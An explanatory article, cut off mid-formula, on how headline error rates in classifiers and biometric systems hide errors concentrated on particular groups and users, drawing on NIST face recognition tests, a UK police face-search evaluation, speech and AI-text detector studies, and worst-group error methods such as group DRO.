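# How average accuracy hides errors concentrated on particular groups and users, and how to measure the concentration

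## What does a headline error rate average over?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label an email as spam, a scan as healthy, or two photographs as showing the same person. Developers usually summarize its quality with an average error rate, the share of test cases it gets wrong. This average makes systems easy to compare, but it doesn't show how the errors are distributed among people. A classifier with a 2% error rate might get one in fifty of each person's cases wrong, or it might get all of one person's cases wrong out of every fifty people and none of anyone else's.

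Research on how error rates differ between groups and users comes mainly from machine learning and biometrics. Machine learning researchers study these differences in work on fairness between demographic groups and on robustness, where a group may be any subset of the data. Biometrics is the recognition of people by their face, voice, fingerprints or habits such as typing rhythm. *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* (Eberz, 2018) traces that field's research on the differences to a 1998 study of speaker recognition that noted large disparities between users. Both fields calculate an error rate for each group or person and then measure how unequal the rates are, which requires knowing what went into the average.

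### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Phones that unlock by face and banks that check callers' voices use biometric verification, which tests whether a new sample comes from the claimed person. The software compares the sample with one stored earlier and outputs a score, higher for greater similarity. In the formulation used by *Fairness in Biometrics* (de Freitas Pereira and Marcel, 2020), the system accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold τ and rejects it otherwise.

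A biometric verification system can wrongly accept a stranger or wrongly reject the legitimate user. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between samples from the same person that it rejects. Authentication papers often call these the false accept rate and the false reject rate.

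Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, sometimes steeply. In a synthetic system that de Freitas Pereira and Marcel constructed, a threshold set to allow one false match per thousand impostor comparisons rejected 0.3% of genuine users. A threshold set for one per ten thousand rejected about 4%, and a threshold set for one per million rejected nearly half. In the late 1990s NIST, the US standards institute, devised the detection error trade-off (DET) curve, which plots the two rates against each other at every possible threshold. The right threshold depends on the use. A false positive rate that suits a phone could cause many disruptions a day at an airport.

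A curve is awkward to quote in an abstract, so researchers often report the equal error rate (EER) instead, the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and the FNMR are equal. It has one real merit. The overall error of a verifier depends on the mix of people who turn up, as Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?*, set out for voice verification:

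overall error = π × FNMR + (1 − π) × FMR

Here π is the share of trials that are genuine. At the EER threshold the two error rates are equal, so π cancels and the overall error is the EER whatever the mix. Brümmer and colleagues also proved a stronger result for perfectly calibrated scores, which correctly express how far the evidence favours "same person" over "different people". If the operator picks the best threshold for the mix, the overall error with such scores is never above the smallest of π, 1 − π and the EER. For example, if one attempt in a hundred comes from an impostor, a calibrated verifier with an EER of 5% errs at most 1% of the time, because accepting everybody would be wrong in only 1% of cases.

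The equal error rate (EER) is measured at the threshold where the false match rate (FMR) equals the false non-match rate (FNMR), but few operators want the two rates to be equal. *SVEva Fair* (2021), a framework for evaluating speaker verification, notes that NIST's speaker recognition evaluations do not promote the EER because it cannot give the two errors different weights. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, deprecates it as a summary statistic. The EER nevertheless remains in use. In a survey of 25 systems that re-check a user's identity throughout a session, Eberz found that the EER, FMR and FNMR were the most common metrics by a wide margin, and that most papers gave only the averages of these metrics.

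### Groups inside the average

The formula for overall error splits the trials into genuine and impostor ones, but the arithmetic works for any split. Let w_g be group g's share of the cases and e_g its error rate. Then the overall error E is the sum over all groups of share times error:

E = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

A system that errs 1% of the time for 95% of people and 30% of the time for the other 5% has an overall error rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%. A developer who sees only that figure cannot tell this system from one that errs 2.45% of the time for everyone. Yet the smaller group experiences 61% of all errors (1.5 of the 2.45 percentage points).

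The identity also fixes how bad things could be. No term in the sum is negative, so a single term w_g e_g cannot exceed E, and therefore

e_g ≤ E / w_g

If the overall error rate is 2.45%, a group that makes up half the population can have an error rate of at most 4.9%. For a group that makes up 5%, the maximum is 49%, and for a group of 2.45% or less, the system could fail every time. The 4.9% and 49% maximums occur only if the system makes no errors on anyone outside the group. If the error rate for the other 95% is at least 1%, the maximum for the 5% group drops from 49% to 30%.

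The headline error rate can fall even as a small group's error rate rises. Suppose a minority group makes up 5% of the test set, and an update cuts the majority's error from 1% to 0.5% but raises the minority's from 30% to 38%. The overall error falls from 2.45% to 2.375%. The overall rate also depends on each group's share of the test set. If the original system were tested on equal numbers from both groups, its overall error would be 15.5%.

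The false match rate (FMR) needs more care because it averages over pairs of people. If testers compare everyone with everyone else, pairs in which both members belong to a 5% group make up only about 0.25% of the total. The FMR within that group can therefore be up to 400 times the overall FMR, compared with 20 times for an error rate averaged over individuals. An overall FMR of 0.1% is compatible with a rate of 40% inside the group. False matches also tend to occur within demographic groups. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel cite several studies that found substantially fewer between groups, so a test that draws its impostors at random from a mixed population mostly measures the easy comparisons.

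### Trials, users and pairs

Even without any division into groups, an average error rate is ambiguous until we know what is being counted. The most common unit is the trial, or single attempt, so a person who makes a hundred attempts has a hundred times the influence of a person who makes one.

Suppose ten employees each use a door 900 times, and the system wrongly rejects them 1% of the time. Ninety others each use it ten times and are wrongly rejected 10% of the time. Each group gets 90 false rejections. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is 180 out of 9,900, or 1.8%, per trial, but 9.1% when averaged over users. The per-trial rate is the right one for estimating how often the system will wrongly reject people tomorrow, and the per-user rate for estimating what a typical employee should expect. In live systems, the per-trial rate can also improve without the system becoming more accurate,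 because people who are often rejected have a reason to use another entrance, and each attempt they no longer make lowers the rate.

ISO/IEC suggest weighting each person's errors in inverse proportion to their number of attempts, to avoid a bias towards heavy users. Some definitions of the error rate already weight users equally. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (2009), for example, defines the false reject rate as the plain mean of the users' individual rates.

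How much the choice of weighting matters depends on how unevenly the data are spread across people. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, had 85 people type 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks and tested four ways of recognising them by their typing. They pooled all trials, so participants who missed weeks counted for less. When they reran the analysis with equal weight for each participant, no result moved by more than 1.7 percentage points and the ranking of the four methods stayed the same. A shift that small is unlikely to change their conclusions, which rest on EERs between roughly 15% and 37%. But it is weak evidence about deployed systems, where some people type much more than others, because the study asked everyone to type the same amount.

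Headline error rates leave some people out. Under the ISO/IEC rules, the FMR and FNMR cover only completed comparisons. Separate failure rates count people the system could not enrol and attempts that gave no usable sample. If 2% of people cannot enrol, 1% of the remaining attempts yield no sample and the FNMR is 1%, then just under 4% of would-be uses fail, about four times the quoted rate. The standard defines a "generalized" false reject rate that includes these failures, but reporting it is optional. Researchers also exclude people who have too little data. *Web-Based Benchmark for Keystroke Dynamics Biometric Systems* (2012) kept only users with at least 20 test samples, which is statistically sensible but removes the least frequent typists.

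The natural unit for false matches is often the pair of attacker and victim. Eberz points out that an average FMR of 10% can describe two very different situations. The system might detect every attacker nine times in ten, in which case it will soon catch them all if it keeps checking. Or it might detect nine attackers in ten immediately and never detect the tenth. In practice, errors do concentrate on particular people. A complete account would be a grid with a rate for every pair, but 30 users already make 870 ordered pairs, and only two of the 25 papers in Eberz's survey printed such a grid.

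### One threshold for everyone, or one each

The EER also depends on whether the analyst sets one threshold for everyone or a separate one for each person. Monaco (2016), in *Robust Keystroke Biometric Anomaly Detection*, defines the two usual versions. For a global or pooled EER, the analyst combines everyone's scores and moves a single threshold until the pooled FMR and FNMR are equal. For a subject EER, the analyst repeats the search for each person separately, then reports the mean and spread of the results. Other papers call the subject EER user-specific, individual or adaptive. *Graph-Based Offline Signature Verification* (2019) reports both kinds.

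The mean of per-user EERs measures how well the scores separate each person from impostors when each person has their own threshold, while the pooled EER measures how well one threshold serves everyone. The pooled EER is usually higher, because a personal threshold can compensate for someone whose scores all run high or low. *Free-text Keystroke Authentication using Transformers* (2023) notes, however, that a personal threshold is hard to set accurately from few samples, and that a fixed global one is more convenient to deploy. In the competition that Monaco describes, each of 300 people had between 8 and 12 genuine test samples, so one person's FNMR could change only in steps of 8 to 12.5 percentage points, which is too coarse to measure an individual EER of 3%. Instead of setting personal thresholds, Monaco's systems rescaled each person's scores with bounds specific to that person, so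 that one threshold would fit everyone better. The best of them reached a pooled EER of 5.32%.

The same choice arises for groups, where it can hide a large difference in treatment. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, with equal numbers of trials and comparisons only within each group. In group A, impostor and genuine scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. Group B's scores have the same spread but are one point higher, with means of 1 and 5. The scores separate genuine users from impostors equally well in both groups, so their DET curves coincide. The EER threshold is 2 for group A and 3 for group B, and at these thresholds each group has an EER of 2.28%.

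Now let the system use one threshold for everybody. The pooled rates are equal at 2.5, halfway between the groups' own thresholds.

| At a shared threshold of 2.5 | False match rate | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.62% | 6.68% |
| Group B | 6.68% | 0.62% |
| Pooled | 3.65% | 3.65% |

Members of group A are locked out nearly eleven times as often as members of group B, while a stranger's attempt to get in is nearly eleven times as likely to succeed against a member of group B as against a member of group A. Equal group EERs therefore do not show that the groups are treated equally. Averaging the two error rates within each group also hides the difference, because the average is 3.65% for both.

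The problem is that the same score means different things in the two groups. A score of 2.5 is 7.4 times as likely to come from a genuine user as from an impostor in group A, but 7.4 times as likely to come from an impostor in group B. A stricter threshold increases the ratio between the groups' false match rates. To get a pooled FMR of 0.1%, the operator would have to move the threshold to about 3.89. Group B's FMR would then be about 0.2% and group A's about 0.005%, a ratio of almost forty. The system would also reject genuine members of group A roughly 45% of the time, compared with 13% for group B.

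The example is artificial, but Brümmer and colleagues demonstrated the underlying failure on real speech. They ran one voice verifier on three data sets and set the threshold using only π, the share of genuine trials, which is the best choice when the scores are perfectly calibrated. On the cleanest recordings, the EER was about 0.1%, but the actual error rate was far higher. The scores separated speakers very well but were shifted relative to the threshold. A different scoring method, trained on more varied data, was much better calibrated on all three sets, so developers can reduce this fault.

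De Freitas Pereira and Marcel object to the alternative of giving each group its own threshold, because it treats people differently by design, which may be unethical, and because the system would first have to classify each person by group and would make errors in doing so. Since deployed systems normally have a single threshold, they also criticise the common practice of comparing groups by their separate error curves, which implicitly gives each group its own threshold and can make an unfair system look fair. They illustrate this with a second synthetic system that has three groups and one threshold. When the threshold was set to target a pooled FMR of one in a thousand, the groups' FNMRs were 0.1%, 0.9% and 7.1%. When the target was one in ten thousand, they were 1.6%, 9.2% and 30.4%.

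ISO/IEC make the same distinction. Ordinary DET curves suit applications that set a threshold for each group. To compare groups in general, the standard recommends two graphs, one of FMR and one of FNMR, each with the threshold on the horizontal axis and a separate trace for every group. Where all groups share a threshold, testers may also draw lines on the DET plot connecting the points for the same threshold. In the example of groups A and B, whose DET curves coincide, only those lines would show that the groups have different error rates at the shared threshold.

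## How large are the gaps between groups in tested systems?

In face recognition, where the evidence is best, false match rates often differ between demographic groups by a factor of ten or more, while false non-match rates often differ by a factor below three. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which drew wide attention to such gaps, tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, using 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. IBM's program misclassified 12.1% of the portraits overall, but 0.3% of those showing lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of those showing darker-skinned women. The programs from Microsoft and Face++ also did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8% and 34.5%. These results do not carry over to face recognition, because the programs do not distinguish one person from another.

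NIST's 2019 report IR 8280 tested 189 face recognition algorithms on about 18 million photographs. It found that false positive rates often varied across groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. The rates on good-quality photographs were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans.

Face recognition has since become far more accurate. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2014 gave them a similarity score that 48% of pairs of strangers would also reach. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave them scores that fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would reach. Groups still differ in how often they are falsely matched.

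### False matches at a single threshold

NIST now publishes error rates by group for the algorithms in its one-to-one tests, in which the software decides whether two photographs show the same person. According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST measures false matches by comparing high-quality frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It uses 50 groups (two sexes, five age groups, five regions) and sets each algorithm's threshold so that its overall false match rate (FMR) is 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000.

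A chart in Grother's June 2026 talk shows the FMR at that threshold for an algorithm made by Innovatrics, for men aged 20 to 35. When both men were born in Poland, the FMR was about 1 in 24,000. It was about 1 in 2,600 for two men born in Mexico, 1 in 1,600 for two born in Vietnam and 1 in 1,550 for two born in Ghana. The Ghanaian rate is about 15 times the Polish rate and 21 times the overall target. When a man born in Poland was compared with one born in Ghana, the rate was 1 in a million or lower.

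A false match rate of 1 in 1,550 may be tolerable when a stranger has one attempt at unlocking one phone. It matters more when software searches a database, because each person on file is another chance of a false match. Suppose the man in a search photo is not in the database, but 10,000 men of the same age and origin are. At the threshold in Grother's chart, the search would produce on average six or seven false matches if he is Ghanaian and 0.4 if he is Polish. An operator would normally choose a stricter threshold for searches, which lowers both numbers but does not necessarily reduce the ratio between them.

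For searches, testers use the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a test with about 350,000 people in the database and 858,000 search photos, divided into eight groups by sex and region of birth. In one example NIST highlights, the FPIR for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women. In another, the FPIR for West African women was about 19 times that for Eastern European women. In a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

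These ratios reflect the make-up of the database as well as the algorithm. It contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur only within a group and each extra person adds the same small risk, the larger number of East Asian women accounts for a factor of about 3.4, which leaves a roughly 60-fold gap per comparison. Under the same assumptions, the 19-fold gap in searches for West African women implies a gap of about 50-fold per comparison, because they have fewer people to be confused with. NIST warns against applying its FPIR figures to other databases.

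### Do the most accurate algorithms avoid the gap?

Defenders of face recognition argue that averages over all algorithms are misleading because buyers can avoid the bad ones. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the US think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, makes this case using data from NIST's 2019 report. With thresholds that gave white men a false positive rate of 0.01%, more than half of the 17 most accurate one-to-one algorithms had rates of 0.03% or lower for black men, Asian men and white women. At another threshold, seven of the top algorithms had no gap between those four groups.

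NIST also wrote in 2019 that it expected more accurate algorithms to have smaller gaps, since they make fewer errors of any kind. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* noted that the most accurate algorithms in NIST's database searches were also the most equitable. The French company Idemia later announced near-identical false match rates between groups for an algorithm that ranked among the best in several of NIST's tests, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*.

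The argument depends heavily on which groups one compares. ITIF's four groups leave out black women and Asian women and are not split by age. The gap is larger with finer groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a vendor of face comparison software, cites a figure from the Federation of American Scientists for the top-performing system as of March 2025. For every false positive among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, that system produced 358 among West African women over 65. Part of the increase comes from comparing more groups, since the highest and lowest rates among 50 groups will lie further apart than those among four. But elderly West African women are real users, and an average over all women or all Africans would hide their rate.

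Accuracy rankings offer little assurance about these gaps. In its one-to-one demographic table, NIST identifies the more accurate algorithms by their false non-match rate (FNMR). A developer can lead on that measure by rarely rejecting genuine users, even if its false matches are concentrated in a few groups. Current data show that the best algorithms can still have a gap, at least in one-to-one comparison. The size of the gap varies enormously between algorithms, so a buyer who checks can avoid the worst.

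### Why the two errors have different causes

False non-matches depend strongly on the photograph. NIST's examples are poor lighting that under-exposes dark skin, strong lighting that over-exposes fair skin, and a fixed camera that photographs very tall or very short people at an angle. Each makes two pictures of the same person look less alike. A better camera or better lighting is often the remedy, and the gap between groups can differ in size from one site to the next even when the software is the same.

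False match rates differ between groups even when every photograph is excellent, so NIST can measure the gap on studio-quality portraits. The rates differ because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to any two members of certain groups, like the shifted scores of groups A and B in the earlier example. NIST attributes this mainly to similar facial anatomy. It also suggests one possible reason an algorithm fails to tell a group's members apart, which is that the group is under-represented in the training data.

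The best evidence for the role of training data is that the pattern changes with the developer's location. In the 2019 tests, MIT Technology Review reported, algorithms developed in Asian countries showed very little difference in false positives between Asian and white faces, while US-developed ones did badly on Asian, African American and Native American faces. NIST noted in 2022 that some Chinese algorithms had higher false match rates for Europeans. Grother told SecurityWeek that the results were an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help. This evidence is indirect, because a company's location is only a rough guide to whose faces it trained on. More data may also do little to help algorithms tell relatives apart. Grother said in his talk that identical twins are a hard case for current algorithms and that same-sex fraternal twins also get high similarity scores.

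Poor images can also cause false matches. Grother shows that comparing very small pictures (32 by 24 pixels) can produce high similarity scores between photos of different people, and that turning the head away from the camera can raise both error rates. This matters for police work, where the search photo is often a still from a security camera.

### The test of the Police National Database

British police search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database with software from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office, the UK interior ministry, commissioned a test of this software from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, and published the results in December 2025. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes how testers recruited 401 volunteers from police cadets and agencies for actors and extras, and photographed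 them with several cameras indoors and outdoors. They added reference photos of the volunteers to about 180,000 custody images, about 30,000 for each sex within each of three ethnic groups (Asian, black and white). This balance removes the database effect that complicates NIST's ratios.

The testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. When the software listed its best candidates with no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. By this measure, the system is close to perfect for every group. But a search with no threshold also returns candidates when the person is not in the database, and all of them are wrong. A threshold removes most of these wrong candidates, but it also removes some correct matches.

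| Threshold | Hit rate, all | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, black | FPIR, black men | FPIR, black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

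The hit rate is the share of searches for people in the database that returned the right person above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, the overall FPIR was 2.7%, which hides the one-in-ten rate for black women. Black women's rate was also roughly 25 times that of black men, a difference hidden by the combined rate for black people. The FPIR also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

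Whether the gap grows or shrinks as the threshold changes depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR for black women was about 100 times that for white women. At 0.70 it was only about five times as high (71.6% against 14.9%), but the difference had grown from about 10 percentage points to 57. The ratio alone would make the looser setting look fairer, although it produces far more false positives for black women.

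Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives but revealed a gap between groups in how often the software found the right person. It correctly matched 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of black subjects, and only 83.0% of black men. In a criminal search, a missed match may benefit the person missed, but it is a loss when police are trying to identify someone who has died or gone missing.

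Displaced scores explain nearly all of the difference between Asian and white women in the table. At a threshold of 0.80, Asian women had an FPIR of 3.0% and a hit rate of 99.2%, and white women had almost the same rates (3.2% and 98.9%) at 0.75. Black women, however, would have been worse off than white women even with a threshold of their own. At 0.85 their FPIR was 1.2% and their hit rate 98.0%, while white women did better on both at 0.80, with 0.1% and 98.6%. In this sample, then, the software was less able to tell black women apart, and no choice of thresholds would have closed the gap.

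The laboratory found the differences by ethnicity and between black women and black men statistically significant, but the size of the ratios is uncertain because the sample was small. It included 60 black women, 51 black men and 168 white people, each searched about ten times against a database that did not include them. The false positive rate for white people was 0.04%, with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, as one would expect if all the false positives came from one person. The standard error for black women was 2.6 percentage points, about twice what one would expect if each woman faced the same risk in every search. This suggests that some of these women had repeated false positives and others had none.

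Police searches differ from the test in ways that affect both the error rates and who is harmed. A false match harms someone in the database who resembles the person in the search photo and is usually of the same group. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top false candidate at a threshold of 0.70 if the search photos had the same mix of people as police arrests. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests it used but 9% of the false candidates, while white men made up 69% of the arrests but 29% of the false candidates. The laboratory stressed that the mix of search photos can matter more than the algorithm's bias. This is right for each group's share of false candidates, since black women's share was 37% when all groups were searched equally often. But even at 9%, black women were heavily over-represented relative to their share of arrests.

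The laboratory still used its balanced database for that estimate. The real database is about a hundred times larger, so false positives should be more common at a given threshold than in the test. If its make-up resembles that of arrests, it holds about six times as many images of black women as the test database, and more than 400 times as many of white men. The ratio between the two groups' false positive rates would then be much smaller than in the test, because white men would have so many more people to be confused with.

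### Which threshold did the police use?

The police had known of the problem for over a year before the results came out. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the *Guardian*, reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the laboratory had found more false matches for women, black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month, after forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

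Police run around 25,000 searches a month, so the higher threshold would have removed every potential match from roughly 10,000 of them. The fall from 56% to 14% does not separate correct matches from false ones, so we cannot tell from it whether the police gave up accuracy or usefulness. In the laboratory, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the hit rate by only seven points. That would suggest most of the lost leads were false if police images were as good as the volunteers' photos, which were generally good, but a correct match from a blurred image may score much lower. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of the technology, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

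The Home Office described the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances", but neither it nor the police chiefs would disclose the threshold the police were using. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that the software returns a true match in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate is 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and reaches 99.0% only at 0.80. If the ministry took its figure from the same results, the police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are large.

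The Home Office's main defence was human review. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must examine every potential match, and police may not act on the software's output alone. The ministry also announced a replacement algorithm from Idemia. A companion Home Office *Summary* (2025) reported that the new software has settings with high search accuracy and no significant demographic variation, but gave no rates. This is only limited reassurance, because the old software's false positive rates also did not differ significantly at a setting of 0.85. The measured rate there was 1.2% for black women and zero for white people, but the test was too small to establish a difference of that size. Whether the replacement is an improvement depends on how many true matches it finds at a setting with no significant demographic variation.

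Emily Keaney, deputy commissioner of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. She asked for urgent clarity. The ICO has since audited several police forces. Its *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) mentions that Essex Police had paused live recognition of passers-by, a different use of the technology, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

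The Home Office asked the police inspectorate HMICFRS to examine how forces use searches of stored images, and the inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. Police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, according to inspectorate figures quoted by CaraComp, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If that share is comparable with the earlier ones, police were still using a loose threshold. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s coverage, reports that the inspectors found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

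The inspectors also found weaknesses in the human review meant to contain the bias. Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence, and some acted without enough corroboration. In a small number of cases, reliance on the software led to inappropriate action. Users had also submitted blurred images and images with several faces. Wilding and Boffey found that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the government's plan for legislation with a new independent oversight body.

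### Speech and text

Large gaps also occur outside face recognition, though the best-known tests are several years old and the products have changed since. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested transcription systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per word spoken, was 0.35 for black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Black men had the highest rate, at 0.41. The gap persisted when black and white speakers said identical phrases, so it was due at least partly to pronunciation, not just vocabulary or grammar. The ratio of about two is smaller than those for false face matches, but transcription errors can occur in every sentence a user speaks.

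In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven programs that claim to detect AI-written prose. On average, the programs wrongly labelled 61% of 91 essays by non-native speakers as machine-written, but they made very few such errors on essays by American eighth-graders. All seven misjudged the same 18 essays, so a student who tried a second detector might well have got the same wrong result.

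The cause resembles the displaced scores in face recognition. Many of the detectors treat predictable wording as a sign that a machine wrote the text, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays, the false positive rate fell to about 12%.

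## How is worst-group error defined, and what happens when it becomes the target?

A test like the National Physical Laboratory's produces a long list of error rates, and anyone comparing systems has to reduce the list to a few numbers. One option is the worst-group error, the highest error rate among a stated list of groups:

worst-group error = max(e₁, e₂, …, eₖ)

Machine learning papers usually report worst-group error as its complement, worst-group accuracy. *HSFM* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, defines this as the lowest accuracy of any group, so 90% worst-group accuracy means 10% worst-group error.

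Researchers also use the unweighted mean of the group errors, the largest gap (the highest error minus the lowest) and the largest ratio (the highest divided by the lowest). These measures can rank the same models differently even when there are only two groups.

| System | Group errors | Worst-group error | Unweighted mean | Largest gap | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% and 10% | 10% | 6% | 8 points | 5 |
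| B | 10% and 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 1 |
| C | 0.1% and 2% | 2% | 1.05% | 1.9 points | 20 |

Both groups have lower error rates under system C than under system A, yet C has by far the largest ratio between them. The unweighted mean puts these three systems in a sensible order, but with many groups it can still hide a high error rate in one of them. If nine groups have an error rate of 1% and one has 30%, the mean is 3.9%. A ratio can also shrink while error rates rise, as it did for black and white women at the looser thresholds in the police test, where the worst-group rate would have shown the increase.

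### Which errors and which groups?

A worst-group error means little unless the type of error and the list of groups are stated. In the police test, black women had the highest false positive rate, but at the strictest threshold black men had the highest rate of missed matches.

A classifier can easily get a perfect score if only one type of error counts. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, point out that a classifier that always answers "no" has no false positives in any group. They illustrate the trade-off between false positives and overall error with COMPAS, a set of arrest records from Florida that researchers use to predict reoffending within two years. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group. Cutting that rate to 5% raised overall error to 39%, and cutting it to zero raised overall error to 44%.

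Splitting a group can raise the worst-group error but never lower it, because a group's error is a weighted average of the errors of its parts. Splitting the police test's ethnic groups by sex nearly doubled the highest false positive rate at a threshold of 0.80. Two worst-group figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same list of groups. Finer splits also leave fewer cases in each group, and the maximum error over many small groups tends to be too high by chance alone.

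Many machine learning benchmarks form groups by combining an attribute with the correct answer, for example "men with blond hair" and "men without blond hair". Every case in such a group has the same correct answer, so the group's error is either a false positive rate or a false negative rate. A classifier that always answers "no" gets every case wrong in the groups where the correct answer is "yes", so its worst-group error is 100%.

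### Why take the maximum?

The overall error is a weighted average of the group errors, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The worst-group error is therefore the highest overall error that any mix of the listed groups could produce, as long as the error within each group stays the same. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to justify training for the worst group. The worst-group error gives developers an upper limit on overall error even when they don't know what mix of these groups will use the system.

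There is also a moral argument for minimising worst-group error. In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls defended inequalities only where they benefit the worst off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this a maximin principle, because it maximises the minimum benefit. Applied to errors, it becomes minimax, which means minimising the highest group error rate. By this standard, error rates of 2% and 10% for two groups are better than 11% for both. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, so applying his principle to a classifier's error rates is only an analogy.

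The main objection to worst-group error is that it doesn't count errors outside the worst group. Suppose one system has error rates of 2%, 2% and 10% in three equal groups, and another has 9.9% in all three. Worst-group error favours the second system, although its error rate is almost five times as high in two groups and only 0.1 percentage points lower in the third. The size of the worst group doesn't affect the measure either. Prioritarians can avoid favouring the second system because they give extra weight to benefits for the worse off but still count everyone else.

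Diana and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer sets a ceiling γ on every group's error and minimises the overall error subject to that ceiling. They note that raising the ceiling slightly can sometimes reduce the overall error a lot.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most research on worst-group accuracy uses a few public datasets in which a misleading cue usually matches the correct label. Sagawa and colleagues built the best known, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

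| Waterbirds training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A program that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Researchers call a cue like the background a spurious correlation because it predicts the answer in the training data but isn't part of what makes the answer correct.

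In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the classifier must predict whether the person has blond hair, and the misleading cue is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a classifier that labeled every woman correctly and every man as not blond would be 99.1% accurate. *SAGE* (2026), which tabulates the group sizes, lists 182 blond men in the validation set, the images developers use to choose between models. Each of those images changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

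Models trained in the standard way do rely on these cues. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, and got 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%, so the network misclassified most blond men while making about one error in twenty overall. Language models have the same problem. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" are more common in the contradictions. A model trained on this dataset had 82.5% average accuracy and 65.7% in its worst group.

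### Training for the worst group

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest of the groups' average losses L_g:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

The maximum equals the highest weighted average that any set of group weights q could give, since the highest is reached by putting all the weight on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore rewrote the problem with weights that add up to 1:

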